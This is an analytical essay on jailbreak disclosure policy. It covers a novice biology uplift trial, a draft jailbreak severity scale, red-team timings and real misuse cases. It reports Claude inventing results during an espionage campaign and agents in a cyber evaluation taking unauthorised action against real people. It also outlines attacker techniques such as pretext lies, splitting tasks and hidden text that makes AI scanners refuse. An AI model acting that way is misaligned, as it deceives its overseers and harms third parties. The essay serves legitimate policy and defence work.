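The largest public trial of whether language models help beginners do laboratory biology took place in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks the participants worked without instruction on five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

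Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, as did five of the 76 with the internet only (6.6%). This difference is well within chance. But far fewer people finished than the researchers had planned for (18.8% of the internet group), so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If language models had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial of this size would have detected it only about 36% of the time.

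The partial results were somewhat better for the language models. People who had them did better on four of the five tasks, and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in an analysis devised afterwards, and estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The margin of error runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so it includes no effect but makes a very large effect unlikely.

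The trial is relevant to jailbreaks because the models ran without the developers' safety classifiers, so participants already had much of what they could have gained from a jailbreak that defeated those classifiers. If unblocked models added little for these people on these tasks, a published method of unblocking them could not have added much either. The same may not be true of experts, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. The trial also did not test the publication of a finding, and it used mid-2025 models; developers have since released more capable ones.

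Written tests can give a very different impression. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of testing by the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that non-experts using language models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for a virus experiment, compared with non-experts using only the internet. Hong's participants had to do the work by hand, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. The two studies used different people and tasks, so manual work may not explain the whole difference in results. But a forbidden answer that looks useful in writing is weak evidence that someone could act on it.

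### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

A developer that receives a report of a jailbreak has to respond within days, so it can't wait for an eight-week trial. In July 2026, after the government order that suspended Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic's partners in the work include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

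The rater scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has. It gets the top score if the model's output would greatly speed up the work of experts.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort, and how little skill with language models, an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
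- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public technique gets the full score, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero.

The sum of the four scores gives a provisional level. If the capability gain is zero, the final rating is CJS-0. Otherwise the rater may raise the provisional level but not lower it. Anthropic suggests raising it when no fix is expected, when the jailbreak is more dangerous combined with other known weaknesses, or when a single output is serious enough by itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software.

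Capability gain is a form of marginal risk, measured against the tools that exist at the time of the rating. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, which became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell then would have been rated serious, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak with the same output would be rated CJS-0 today, because every scanner detects the flaw. At the other end of the scale, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes Anthropic's example of a CJS-4 jailbreak, a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack.

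### Rating an invented finding

Suppose a university researcher finds a jailbreak that gets a hosted model to find fairly difficult flaws in several kinds of software and write exploits for them. This saves a competent attacker some days of work, and no free model can do it. The jailbreak usually works within two or three attempts. The researcher reports it only to the developer. The table rates the jailbreak at that point, as it would stand if she published the method, and at a later date when a free model can do the same work without a jailbreak.

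| | Reported privately | Method published | A free model has caught up |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability gain** | Medium | Medium | Zero |
| **Breadth** | High | High | Not scored |
| **Ease of weaponization** | High | High | Not scored |
| **Discoverability** | Zero | Full | Not scored |
| **Likely level** | CJS-2 | CJS-3 | CJS-0 |

The CJS-2 and CJS-3 ratings are approximate, since another rater could reasonably score the first three axes higher or lower. The CJS-0 rating is certain, because rating stops when the capability gain is zero.

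Publication changes only the discoverability score, and here that raises the jailbreak's rating by about one level. If criminals had already been trading the method, its rating would have been that high before the researcher published. The rating therefore depends on what attackers already know, and both the researcher and the developer may be unable to find that out.

The rating measures only how much danger this jailbreak adds. It fell to CJS-0 because attackers can now get at least as much help without the jailbreak, so software owners are no safer than before. An official who wanted to know the total danger they face would need to look at what all available models can do.

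Adding the scores together may also cause mistakes. A public jailbreak that is broad and easy to use but helps attackers only slightly could outscore a confidential one that gives experts a lot of help with one kind of attack. The rules let the rater correct this by raising the second rating, but not by lowering the first.

### Who should do the rating

Most outside critics support having a scale but are less happy about who controls it. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) object to developers grading reports about their own models. Developers like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, so they have a reason to understate the severity of a successful jailbreak. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers, and he and Barton-Cooper write that developers contest the severity of its findings.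 Barton-Cooper and Gleave want researchers to be able to appeal to an independent expert, and they eventually want a separate organisation to receive and grade reports.

The developers may sometimes have been right in those disputes, since researchers who hope for a reward or attention have a reason to exaggerate. The case for an independent grader therefore doesn't depend on developers being less honest than researchers.

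Anthropic modelled its draft jailbreak scale on CVSS, a standard score from 0 to 10 for the severity of software flaws. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* points out that CVSS leaves out whether attackers are using a flaw and whether the affected computer is exposed to them. It cites research which found that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS score alone worked no better than choosing at random. The draft jailbreak scale has similar gaps. The same jailbreak may matter very little in a customer service chatbot but could be disastrous in a model that runs a company's servers.

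The newsletter also argues that an independent body should own the scale, because the companies drafting it sell the models it would rate. It suggests OWASP, a security organisation that is developing its own scoring system. The newsletter's author discloses being a founding member of the OWASP project.

A few days before the draft appeared, CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) proposed that American government agencies assess jailbreaks, also on four axes. Three of them (universality, unlocks and diffusion) roughly match Anthropic's breadth, capability gain and discoverability. The fourth, depth, is whether a jailbreak works only for a single question and answer or keeps working while a model carries out a long task by itself. Anthropic has no separate axis for this, although a cyberattack usually takes many steps.

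Neither set of axes covers what a finding does for defenders, so a rating can't settle by itself whether to publish.

### How hard safeguards are to defeat

The best measurements on the benefit side are of how much work it takes to get past a model's safeguards. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute pose as attackers and look for universal jailbreaks, and they have found one in every system they have tested. Using requests for help with biological misuse, they compared two leading models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the earlier model's safeguards and more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, for the later one's.

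Part of this increase arose because the expert defeated the first model with a publicly known weakness but had to develop a new method for the second. A published jailbreak that still works may therefore save an expert several hours, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer to develop one. The comparison also suggests that publication does not reliably lead to repairs, since the first model's developer had left a publicly known weakness open.

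Progress has been uneven. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that the institute needed 5 hours to jailbreak a model for biological misuse requests but only 10 minutes for other harmful requests, and that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Even among recent models, the time needed for the same kind of request varied greatly between developers. The institute does not name the two models it compared, so some of the fortyfold increase may be due to differences between companies.

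The figures for 2026 do not clearly continue the trend. CNAS reports that in January, Anthropic's testers had spent more than 1,700 hours on a new defence without finding a universal jailbreak. In February, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In April, the institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. It also found a jailbreak for Fable 5 within hours. That jailbreak at first worked only for single exchanges, but the institute extended it to long autonomous tasks within days.

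These tests show that the hours needed depend on the testers' tools as well as on the safeguards. They covered different models and probably different kinds of request, so they are not evidence that safeguards got worse. A technique that makes testing quicker can also make attacks quicker, if attackers can get and use it.

### Whether outside testing caused the improvement

Safeguards do not seem to improve just because models become more capable. The institute found that differences in general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attack. It attributes stronger safeguards mainly to how much effort and money a company put into developing, testing and deploying them. Companies trained models differently, added systems that monitor conversations, and worked harder to find and repair universal jailbreaks. Outside testers can help directly with this last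 task, and their findings may persuade a company to pay for the other two.

Fable 5 is the clearest case of an outside finding leading to a repair. After Amazon's researchers reported a technique, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked it in over 99% of cases. Resilient Cyber writes that a US government testing centre confirmed this. Without the report, the repair would not have come when it did. But blocking one technique is a much smaller gain than making every technique harder, and the new classifier also blocked more harmless requests.

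There are also signs that publishing findings is often not enough to make companies repair their models. Researchers working with one of the two critics of disclosure, Barton-Cooper and Gleave, found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. If publication alone led to repairs, such combinations should have stopped working. Defenses have also improved most against biological misuse, which companies chose to defend against most heavily, even though people have published jailbreaks for all sorts of harmful requests.

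Much of the testing that helped took place under agreements between developers and the institute. This supports giving skilled outsiders access and having them report their findings privately. It provides less evidence about independent researchers, whom a safe harbor would mainly protect, and very little about publishing complete methods.

### How long secrecy can help

Withholding a jailbreak protects people only while attackers have no other way to get the same help. For a leading hosted model, this protection often ends when a comparable model with downloadable weights appears, because attackers can cheaply remove the downloadable model's safeguards. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The institute had measured a gap of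 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

The gap is counted from the closed model's release, so secrecy helps for less time when a jailbreak is found later. If a researcher finds one three months after release, the same ability may be freely available one to four months after that. Waiting for a 90-day deadline could take up most or all of that time.

This changes the figures in the earlier example, in which an unfixed jailbreak led to a loss of 10 a month for 24 months. If a free model instead catches up after five and a half months, and the jailbreak adds no further loss after that, the harm from publishing at once falls from 240 to 55, and the harm from silence falls from 100 to about 7. Silence still does the least harm, but the gap between it and publishing at once shrinks from 140 to about 48.

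Keeping a finding secret for a few months only postpones attacks unless defenders use the time to prepare. The institute uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period after defenders learn of a dangerous ability and before attackers can use it. Software owners could use this time to find and repair the flaws that a new model can detect.

Some methods are worth keeping secret for longer. If a jailbreak exploits a weakness that every new model shares, then each time a developer releases a better model, the jailbreak will unlock abilities that no open model has yet. The lag figures are for cyber tasks, and in biology, open-weight developers may be able to widen the gap by removing dangerous material from the training data. The institute has seen early evidence that this can work, but it isn't clear how well it would hold up in practice.

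### The missing experiment

This evidence does not show how much a published finding helps attackers, because the trial with novices varied access to models and the institute's testers compared different models. The missing experiment would give the same model and task to two similar groups of people, only one of which has the published finding, and compare their success.

Researchers could borrow much of Hong and colleagues' design, including random assignment, a plan registered in advance, and assessors who don't know who is in which group. Three groups would be better than two, because comparing them would show separately how much attackers gain from learning that a flaw exists and from learning how to exploit it. The comparison group would have the internet, older jailbreaks and open-weight models. The second group would also have an announcement that the model has a flaw, without the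 details. The third would have all of this and the full method.

The experiment should use a finding about a flaw that a researcher reported privately and the developer has already fixed in its public model. The developer would keep an older copy that still has the flaw on an isolated network for the experiment. Participants would then learn a method that no longer works on the public model, though the organisers should first check that close variants don't work there either. The organisers should also vet the participants and record everything participants ask the model.

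The forbidden material can be harmless. The developer could train the copy to protect an invented secret, such as the recipe for an imaginary substance, with the same safeguards it uses for information about real weapons. Trying to extract the secret would show whether the finding defeats those safeguards. To learn whether the finding helps anyone do harm, the researchers could have participants try to break into a purpose-built computer network, which the institute already uses to test models. The researchers would plant the flaws themselves and include no real company's systems.

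Participants should range from beginners to professional security testers, since Shevlane and Dafoe expect publication to help people in the middle of that range most. The organisers would need tasks that a fair share of people can finish. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in success from 5% to 10%, they would need about 430 people in each group, compared with about 90 for an increase from 30% to 50%. Recording intermediate steps would also help, as it did in the laboratory trial.

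AI agents could replace some of the attackers at much lower cost. The institute has used a related design in biology, testing whether coding agents can re-create published AI tools from limited information. However, during one of the institute's routine cyber evaluations, agents took sustained and unauthorised action against real people and organisations. An experiment that gives agents a working jailbreak should therefore run without internet access, and its comparison group would have to search a saved copy of the web.

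The same experiment could measure some of the benefit. The organisers could give the announcement to one team of defenders and the full method to another, and record how long each takes to build a filter that stops the attack and its variants. If the announcement helped defenders nearly as much as the method did, but gave attackers much less help than the method did, researchers would have good reason to publish the announcement and withhold the method.

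## Whether attackers have used published safety findings

Until someone runs that experiment, the most direct evidence comes from records of real misuse. Google and Anthropic regularly report on people they have caught misusing AI models, mostly for hacking. If published safety findings often helped attackers, these reports would probably describe criminals or spies who used jailbreaks from research papers to do harm.

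The table sorts twelve cases that the two companies have reported since January 2025, chosen because it is fairly clear how the attacker dealt with the safeguards. None of them clearly involved published research.

| How the attacker dealt with safeguards | Cases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Used published research | 0 | None |
| Used a publicly shared method of unknown origin | 3 | The jailbreak attempts failed; the other two cases involved tools for opening or pooling accounts |
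| Apparently used a method of their own | 7 | Four worked at least in part, one failed, two are unclear |
| Defeated no safeguard | 2 | The model helped with requests that looked harmless |

The table counts reported cases rather than attackers. Three of the twelve cases come from a single Google report, and each of those three covers several attackers. The table does not include OpenAI's similar reports. The third row includes the word "apparently" because the companies seldom say where an attacker learned a method.

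### Copied jailbreaks

The clearest examples of copying date from January 2025. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) describes how government-backed hackers and propagandists used Gemini, Google's chatbot. In a handful of cases, attackers pasted in a public jailbreak prompt and added a simple request, such as one for ransomware. All of these attempts failed.

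One state-backed group tried two public prompts. With the first, it obtained harmless code for converting data between formats, but Gemini refused the follow-up request. With the second, it asked for a tool to flood websites with traffic, and the group gave up when Gemini refused. Google Threat Intelligence Group printed an example of a public jailbreak from the code-sharing site GitHub but did not say who wrote the attackers' prompts. The writers may have been researchers, hobbyists or other criminals, and people may have reposted and altered the prompts many times before the attackers found them.

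These failures are only weak evidence that public jailbreaks are harmless. A developer can search for the exact text of a public prompt and block it, so copied prompts should fail more often than new ones if the developer keeps up with published prompts. The UK AI Security Institute's tests showed that not all developers do.

The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes the other two cases of copying, which both involve accounts with AI companies. One group linked to China tried to use a public script that automatically opens premium accounts. Another used public tools to pool many accounts for Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's models. Pooling makes it harder for a company to notice misuse or to stop it by closing an account, but it also lets people share the cost of a subscription. Google did not trace any of these tools to safety research.

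### Lying about the purpose

Attackers have had more success by lying about why they want help. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group, believed by Anthropic to be sponsored by the Chinese state, that used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. The operators claimed to be testing defences for legitimate security firms. They also built software that split each attack into small tasks that individually looked routine to Claude.

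Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It sometimes invented results, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check what it told them. The deception worked until the sustained activity triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days, Anthropic closed the accounts it identified, and it also improved its classifiers.

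Anthropic does not say how the group arrived at this method. A similar method in an earlier paper would be poor evidence of copying, because fraudsters have long posed as professionals and programmers routinely divide large jobs into small ones. Such papers are also easy to find, since researchers and hobbyists had discussed both role-play and splitting up harmful requests well before 2025.

Google has reported several cases of attackers telling Gemini similar lies. One group told Gemini that the model was a security expert examining a router. Another, APT31, claimed to be a security expert and got Gemini to analyse vulnerabilities and draft plans for testing them, according to @IT's *「攻撃者もAIリソースが欲しい」 Googleが暴く9つの最新AI悪用事例* (2026). iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* describes attackers who pretended to be students in hacking competitions. The Android malware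 PROMPTSPY carries a fixed prompt that gives Gemini an innocent role, then has it work out where to tap on the victim's screen.

ynet's *גוגל* reported that a criminal group known as TeamPCP hid text in malicious code that made AI security scanners refuse to process the file, so the code escaped inspection. This is the only one of the seven cases in which the attackers wanted the model to refuse. The seventh case is the attackers in Google's January 2025 report who only reworded a refused request or sent it again, without success.

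Attackers can get a model's help by lying about their purpose because honest people make many of the same requests. Security testers also ask models to look for flaws in routers, so a developer that refused all such requests would turn them away too. As long as a simple lie is enough, publishing a jailbreak adds little risk of this kind of misuse.

That could change as safeguards improve, because attackers who can no longer get help by lying will have more use for a jailbreak that somebody else has worked out. The September 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* describes only one misuse case involving Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models, an attempt to copy a model's abilities by training another on its answers. The report covers December 2025 to August 2026, and Fable 5 came out only in June, so it is too early to tell whether attackers will turn to published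 jailbreaks.

### Misuse without a jailbreak

Most of the activity in Google's January 2025 report did not require tricking Gemini. Government-backed groups from more than 20 countries used it to translate text, correct code, gather information on organisations and read about publicly known software flaws. Gemini generally helped with these tasks and refused openly malicious ones. Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded that attackers were working faster but had not gained new abilities.

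By November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group (2025) had found attackers using malware that calls on an AI model while it runs. Such malware does not always need to defeat a safeguard. HONESTCUE, for example, sends Gemini requests for code that are harmless in themselves, then combines the answers in a harmful way. Publishing or withholding jailbreaks would make no difference to a program like this. @IT reported that Google considered HONESTCUE an experiment by a small group.

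Some attackers use stolen access to AI. Anthropic reported that criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment, took an AI access key from one victim's software supplier and used it for about three weeks to attack others. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* describes similar thefts that cost the victim over $100,000 in a day. Theft is also a risk for a technical safe harbor, because relaxing a developer's restrictions for vetted researchers makes their accounts more valuable to thieves, however careful the vetting.

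### Published security work that attackers did use

Attackers use published research when it saves them work. Google's May 2026 report describes hackers experimenting with an add-on for Claude that contains more than 85,000 real software vulnerabilities. A Chinese bug bounty platform, which rewards people for reporting flaws, collected these vulnerabilities between 2010 and 2016. The examples help a model examine code as an experienced tester would.

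Public tools appear in reports of attacks more often than research does. The espionage group that Anthropic exposed in 2025 relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools made for security testing. By November 2026, attackers were using or testing five open-source frameworks for coordinating several AI agents, according to Kumari's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats*. Someone used a modified version of one of them, PentAGI, to scan organisations in Asia for about a month. NTN24 reported that when attackers use models to exploit software flaws that already have a patch, the models also draw on published research and demonstration code.

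These cases do not belong in the table's first row, because a tool for attacking software is different from a finding that an AI model's safeguard fails. But they make it hard to argue that the row is empty because attackers ignore published security research. A likelier explanation is that an attack tool saves attackers a lot of work, while a jailbreak saves little if they can get the model's help by lying to it. Google's chief threat analyst told the Hindustan Times (*Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*) that attackers were mostly still targeting known, unfixed problems, but faster and on a larger scale.

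One attacker in Anthropic's September 2026 report also appeared to collect reports that researchers had submitted to bug bounty programmes, to prepare attacks on particular companies. He claimed to have received bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies he had broken into and extorted. If the claim is true, he is a real example of the impostor companies fear. A legal safe harbor would not protect him, but a programme that judged reports only on their quality might well pay him.

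Attackers can learn from threat reports. In November 2025 Anthropic outlined how the espionage group had organised its AI agents, and predicted that the techniques would spread. By September 2026 it had seen the same arrangement among every class of attacker it investigated. Public frameworks organise agents in much the same way, so this does not show that anyone copied the report. Other developers could also use the report to look for similar activity on their own services.

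### What the empty row can show

The twelve cases are a small part of the record. The catalogue Malpedia lists 37 attackers or groups that Anthropic labels in its September 2026 report, but omits at least one, a Russian espionage group. Many cases are impossible to sort because a company describes what the attackers did but not how they got the model to comply.

The Russian group, for example, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and had AI agents rewrite its malware until security products stopped detecting it. Anthropic describes the attacks in detail but not what the operators told Claude. Google investigated a criminal who used an AI coding chatbot to steal thousands of passwords and other credentials in under six hours. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes his prompt and instructions,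 but not whether he had to bypass a safeguard.

Even when investigators can read the prompts, they may not recognise a published source, because attackers reword what they copy and don't cite it. If all seven attackers in the table's third row had learned their methods from published research, and investigators recognised such a source one time in ten, they would have a 48% chance of missing it in all seven cases. If they recognised it half the time, that chance would be below 1%. The real rate is unknown, so the empty row could be weak or fairly strong evidence that attackers rarely use published findings.

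The choice of cases also affects what these reports can show. Anthropic writes that its examples "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel activity, which would exclude a petty criminal who pastes in an old jailbreak. Google's January 2025 report is more systematic, but it covers government-backed groups, which need the least help. The companies' records do include people of middling skill, whom Shevlane and Dafoe expected publication to help most. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a man with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware, and CyberScoop mentions Chinese undergraduates who ran an operation producing exploits. Cases like these would be a better place to look for the influence of published research than the work of a large intelligence service.

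Companies also have their own reasons for choosing what to report. A developer may be glad to announce that a public jailbreak failed, but reluctant to admit that one worked because the developer had not fixed a known flaw. But a developer that wanted to discourage outside testing would have a reason to publicize a crime that began with a researcher's paper, so it would be surprising if such a developer had a clear example and never mentioned it.

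Each company mostly sees activity on its own service. One Chinese espionage group switched between Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's Codex during one operation, so no single developer could see all of its requests. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a case usually begins when the company's detection tools, its enforcement staff, a partner or public information points to something suspicious. A jailbreak that raises no suspicion may therefore never lead to a case.

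Models with downloadable weights leave even fewer records. ynet reported that another Chinese espionage group installed such models on its victims' cloud systems, where no AI company could monitor their use. Researchers have published ways to remove these models' safety training, so attackers could be using this research regularly without developers being able to see it.

The cases are also nearly all about hacking, so they provide little evidence about rarer, more serious harms. Anthropic's September 2026 report does include biological misuse, and WDBO reported that someone had asked Claude to help make a virus more harmful. One successful attempt of that kind could matter more than many failed attempts to write ransomware.

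### Evidence from outside the companies

News coverage provides little independent evidence because most of it repeats what the companies found. Fortune (2025), for example, repeated Google's account of the group that tried several public jailbreaks. Public databases of AI incidents have the same limitation where they rely on news reports, since journalists who learn of a fraud rarely see the prompts used to commit it.

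Sellers on underground forums advertised a service called Xanthorox as a custom AI for producing malware and phishing messages. Google's investigators found that it actually combined commercial models, including Gemini, with open-source software, @IT reported. The sellers depended on models whose developers forbid such uses. How they got those models to produce this material matters because one working jailbreak built into such a service could serve all its customers, including people who have never read a research paper.

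Studies that count jailbreaks posted on forums measure how many are available. They can date a method's first appearance and sometimes show that it circulated before a researcher published it, but they cannot show who used it for a crime. Many people share jailbreaks out of curiosity or for amusement.

Malware that contains its own prompt is better evidence of whether attackers have used published findings, because anyone with a copy can compare the prompt with earlier papers and forum posts without needing the AI developer's logs. One example is PROMPTSPY, which the security company ESET first identified and whose prompt Google later analysed. Outsiders have no comparable record when attackers type their prompts by hand.

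### Data that would settle the question

Anthropic's records of banned accounts are a good starting point for checking whether attackers have used published safety findings. The company banned 832 accounts for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026 and wrote a summary of each one's activity. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% of them, or about 560, used AI to make offensive tools such as malware. These figures describe what people used Claude for, but an independent reviewer could go back to the prompts and record how each person dealt with the safeguards and whether the method had already been published. If the reviewer read 300 accounts chosen at random and found no published methods, the true share of banned accounts that used one would probably be below about 1%, assuming the reviewer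 could recognise such methods reliably. The result would still cover only people Anthropic had caught.

A match between an attack and a published method would show only that the two are similar, so the reviewer would also need dates. When a researcher reports a jailbreak privately, the developer learns the method before the public does and can search its logs for earlier use. Publication probably helped attackers more if use began only afterward than if they were already using the method. To account for general changes in misuse, the developer should compare the use of published jailbreaks with the use of others that researchers reported in the same months but did not publish, as Arora and colleagues did with software flaws.

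Researchers could make copying easier to recognise by including a harmless but unusual phrase in any prompt they publish. A developer that found the phrase in its logs would know where the prompt came from, though people could remove the phrase by rewording the prompt. Most people who try a new jailbreak probably mean no harm, so counting everyone who pasted in the prompt would greatly exaggerate the damage. The developer would also have to check what each account did next.

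Logs can't show whether attackers used published findings with models they run themselves. Investigators would have to examine the attackers' own computers, which is sometimes possible. Google found an exposed server holding files of instructions and background knowledge for a criminal's AI agents, along with a system that later managed more than 23,800 stolen passwords and keys. Kumari describes another exposed server, whose software used both commercial and locally run models to find and exploit flaws without human help. Files like these could contain a copied jailbreak, a script for removing a model's safeguards or a saved research paper. If investigators routinely recorded whether they found such material, and police did the same with seized computers, the first row of the table would depend less on what AI companies happen to notice.

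## How much research is deterred, and what protection changes

A test that a researcher decided not to run leaves nothing for investigators to find, unlike a jailbreak copied to a criminal's computer. Evidence about deterred research therefore comes mostly from the rules that might have stopped people and from researchers' accounts of what they gave up.

### The rules at seven companies

Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere in early 2024. The leading companies' terms of service prohibited most tests that could expose a safety flaw, including attempts to jailbreak a model. A researcher who broke the terms could lose her account, often without learning why. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney showed evidence of an appeals process.

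A rule deters less if nobody enforces it, and OpenAI's enforcement was often lax. But the authors also knew of researchers whose accounts had been suspended by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and, most often, Midjourney during public-interest work. They withheld most of the details to keep the researchers anonymous, so outsiders can't check how many cases there were or what the researchers had done. A suspended researcher could lose hundreds of dollars in fees, and the company might also block her credit card and email address. For a university group, losing the other work that depended on the account may be worse.

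Some companies' terms discouraged people from looking for evidence of copyright infringement. Midjourney warned users that if they knowingly infringed and it cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Meta's licence for Llama 2 ended access for anyone who used the model's outputs in a lawsuit over intellectual property. When the New York Times sued OpenAI, the company alleged in its defence that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

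Longpre et al. also describe informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues. Many researchers waited for someone else to test a company's model, then did only what that person had done without penalty. Some chose milder attacks than they might have, or showed their findings only to close contacts. The authors call this an imperfect sample because it leaves out people who never began, whether from fear or lack of access. That omission makes deterrence look smaller than it is, but the authors were also campaigning for a safe harbor and talking to people they knew, which could make it look larger.

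Research continued, mostly on OpenAI's models and on Meta's Llama, which researchers can run on their own machines without an account that could be suspended. The rules may therefore have shifted research from some companies' models to others', as well as stopping some of it. A researcher who tests Llama because she is afraid to test Midjourney may still find flaws, but Midjourney's customers will learn little about the product they use.

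### Four surveys

Surveys of security researchers and of people who study social media have larger samples. In 2016, a working group convened by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration surveyed security researchers for *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions*. Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues (2017) surveyed members of mailing lists devoted to software flaws for *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research*. Sheila Dang of Reuters reported a 2023 survey of people who study X, formerly Twitter. For *Under Pressure*, the journalists Doe and Whittaker (2026) asked security researchers and other journalists about threats.

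| Who answered | Legal worries or threats | Effect on their work |
|---|---|---|
| 414 security researchers (2016) | 60% worried about legal action when deciding whether to report a flaw | 4% usually kept flaws to themselves |
| 110 security researchers (2017) | 49% had feared legal action and 22% had received a threat of it | 38% had passed over a target because of legal concerns |
| 167 social media researchers (2023) | 62% were concerned about legal action | They had cancelled, stalled or moved 104 projects after X restricted access |
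| 90 security researchers and 22 journalists (2025–26) | About half had received a legal threat | 44% said fear of threats, legal or criminal, had affected their work |

In the 2016 survey, researchers ticked any reason that had made them hesitate to report a flaw they had already found. The survey did not cover tests that people never ran. Most of those who worried seem to have reported their flaws anyway, since 92% of respondents usually told the vendor or went through a third party. NTIA concluded that fear of legal action was not a barrier in itself, though it could push researchers away from their usual practice.

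Gamero-Garrido and colleagues invited 1,369 people to a survey on the challenges that researchers face. The invitation did not mention the law, so it did not especially attract people with a legal grievance. Respondents rated legal concerns, an unpopular product, no access to relevant data, too little computing power and too much time needed as possible reasons for having passed over a target. They were 1.5 times as likely to strongly agree with the legal reason as with the others on average. They were also slightly more likely to strongly disagree with it, so legal risk seems to matter a great deal to some researchers and not at all to others.

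A quarter of the people who said they had never feared legal action still agreed that legal concerns had kept them from a target. Perhaps they avoid hostile companies so early that they never feel afraid. Only 8% of the people invited completed the survey, so the sample may not be typical, even if the invitation was neutral.

Counting people also doesn't show how many projects never started because of legal fears. Suppose each respondent had considered ten targets. If the 38% who passed over a target for legal reasons did so once each, those fears prevented about 4% of the projects, but 19% if they did so five times each.

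Doe and Whittaker advertised their survey as one about threats, which they acknowledge could have attracted people who had received them. The higher rate of legal threats in their survey is therefore poor evidence that companies have become more hostile since 2017. Of the respondents who received a legal threat, 63% did not retract or change their work. Some of the others had no lawyer, or had an employer that decided not to fight. The 44% who said fear affected their work include people afraid of criminals, who had threatened 31% of the researchers.

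None of these surveys singled out people who test AI models. A security researcher can buy a router and take it apart at home, but someone testing a hosted model needs the company to keep giving them access. The threat of losing an account therefore probably deters AI researchers more than it deters the people in these surveys.

### Asking for permission

A researcher who fears a lawsuit could first ask the company for permission. According to *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025), the company's consent can remove most of the legal risk. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues tested how easily researchers can get it. Four established security researchers, two professors and two independents, wrote to 75 companies that sell consumer electronics or software and asked to look for flaws in a particular product.

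Fifteen companies agreed and five refused. The others did not reply, let the exchange lapse, or insisted on something such as a phone call, which the study's design ruled out. The professors got permission from 13 of the 38 companies they approached, and the independent researchers got it from 2 of 37.

Some of the companies that didn't reply may never have received the request. Excluding those, and the exchanges that the research team broke off, the figures are 13 of 33 for the professors and 2 of 20 for the independents. Four people are too few to represent two professions, and the professors' companies were more likely to have a disclosure policy, which may have made them more willing to agree. Still, the gap is wide and unlikely to be due to chance.

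All but two of the 15 companies attached conditions to their permission. Most wanted advance warning of the results, four wanted editorial control over the published report, and two required a non-disclosure agreement. Permission on those terms protects researchers during testing but may stop them from disclosing what they find.

The deterrence that the study was trying to measure also affected the study itself. Three researchers agreed to send requests and then withdrew, two of them because they feared retribution from companies that they dealt with or that funded some of their work.

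Asking for permission is even less practical for AI research that compares several developers' models. If each company decided independently and agreed as often as those in the study, a professor would have about a 4% chance of getting permission from all three companies, and an independent researcher would have almost no chance. With a legal safe harbor, a company in effect gives permission in advance to everyone who follows its rules.

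### What researchers do with flaws they are afraid to report

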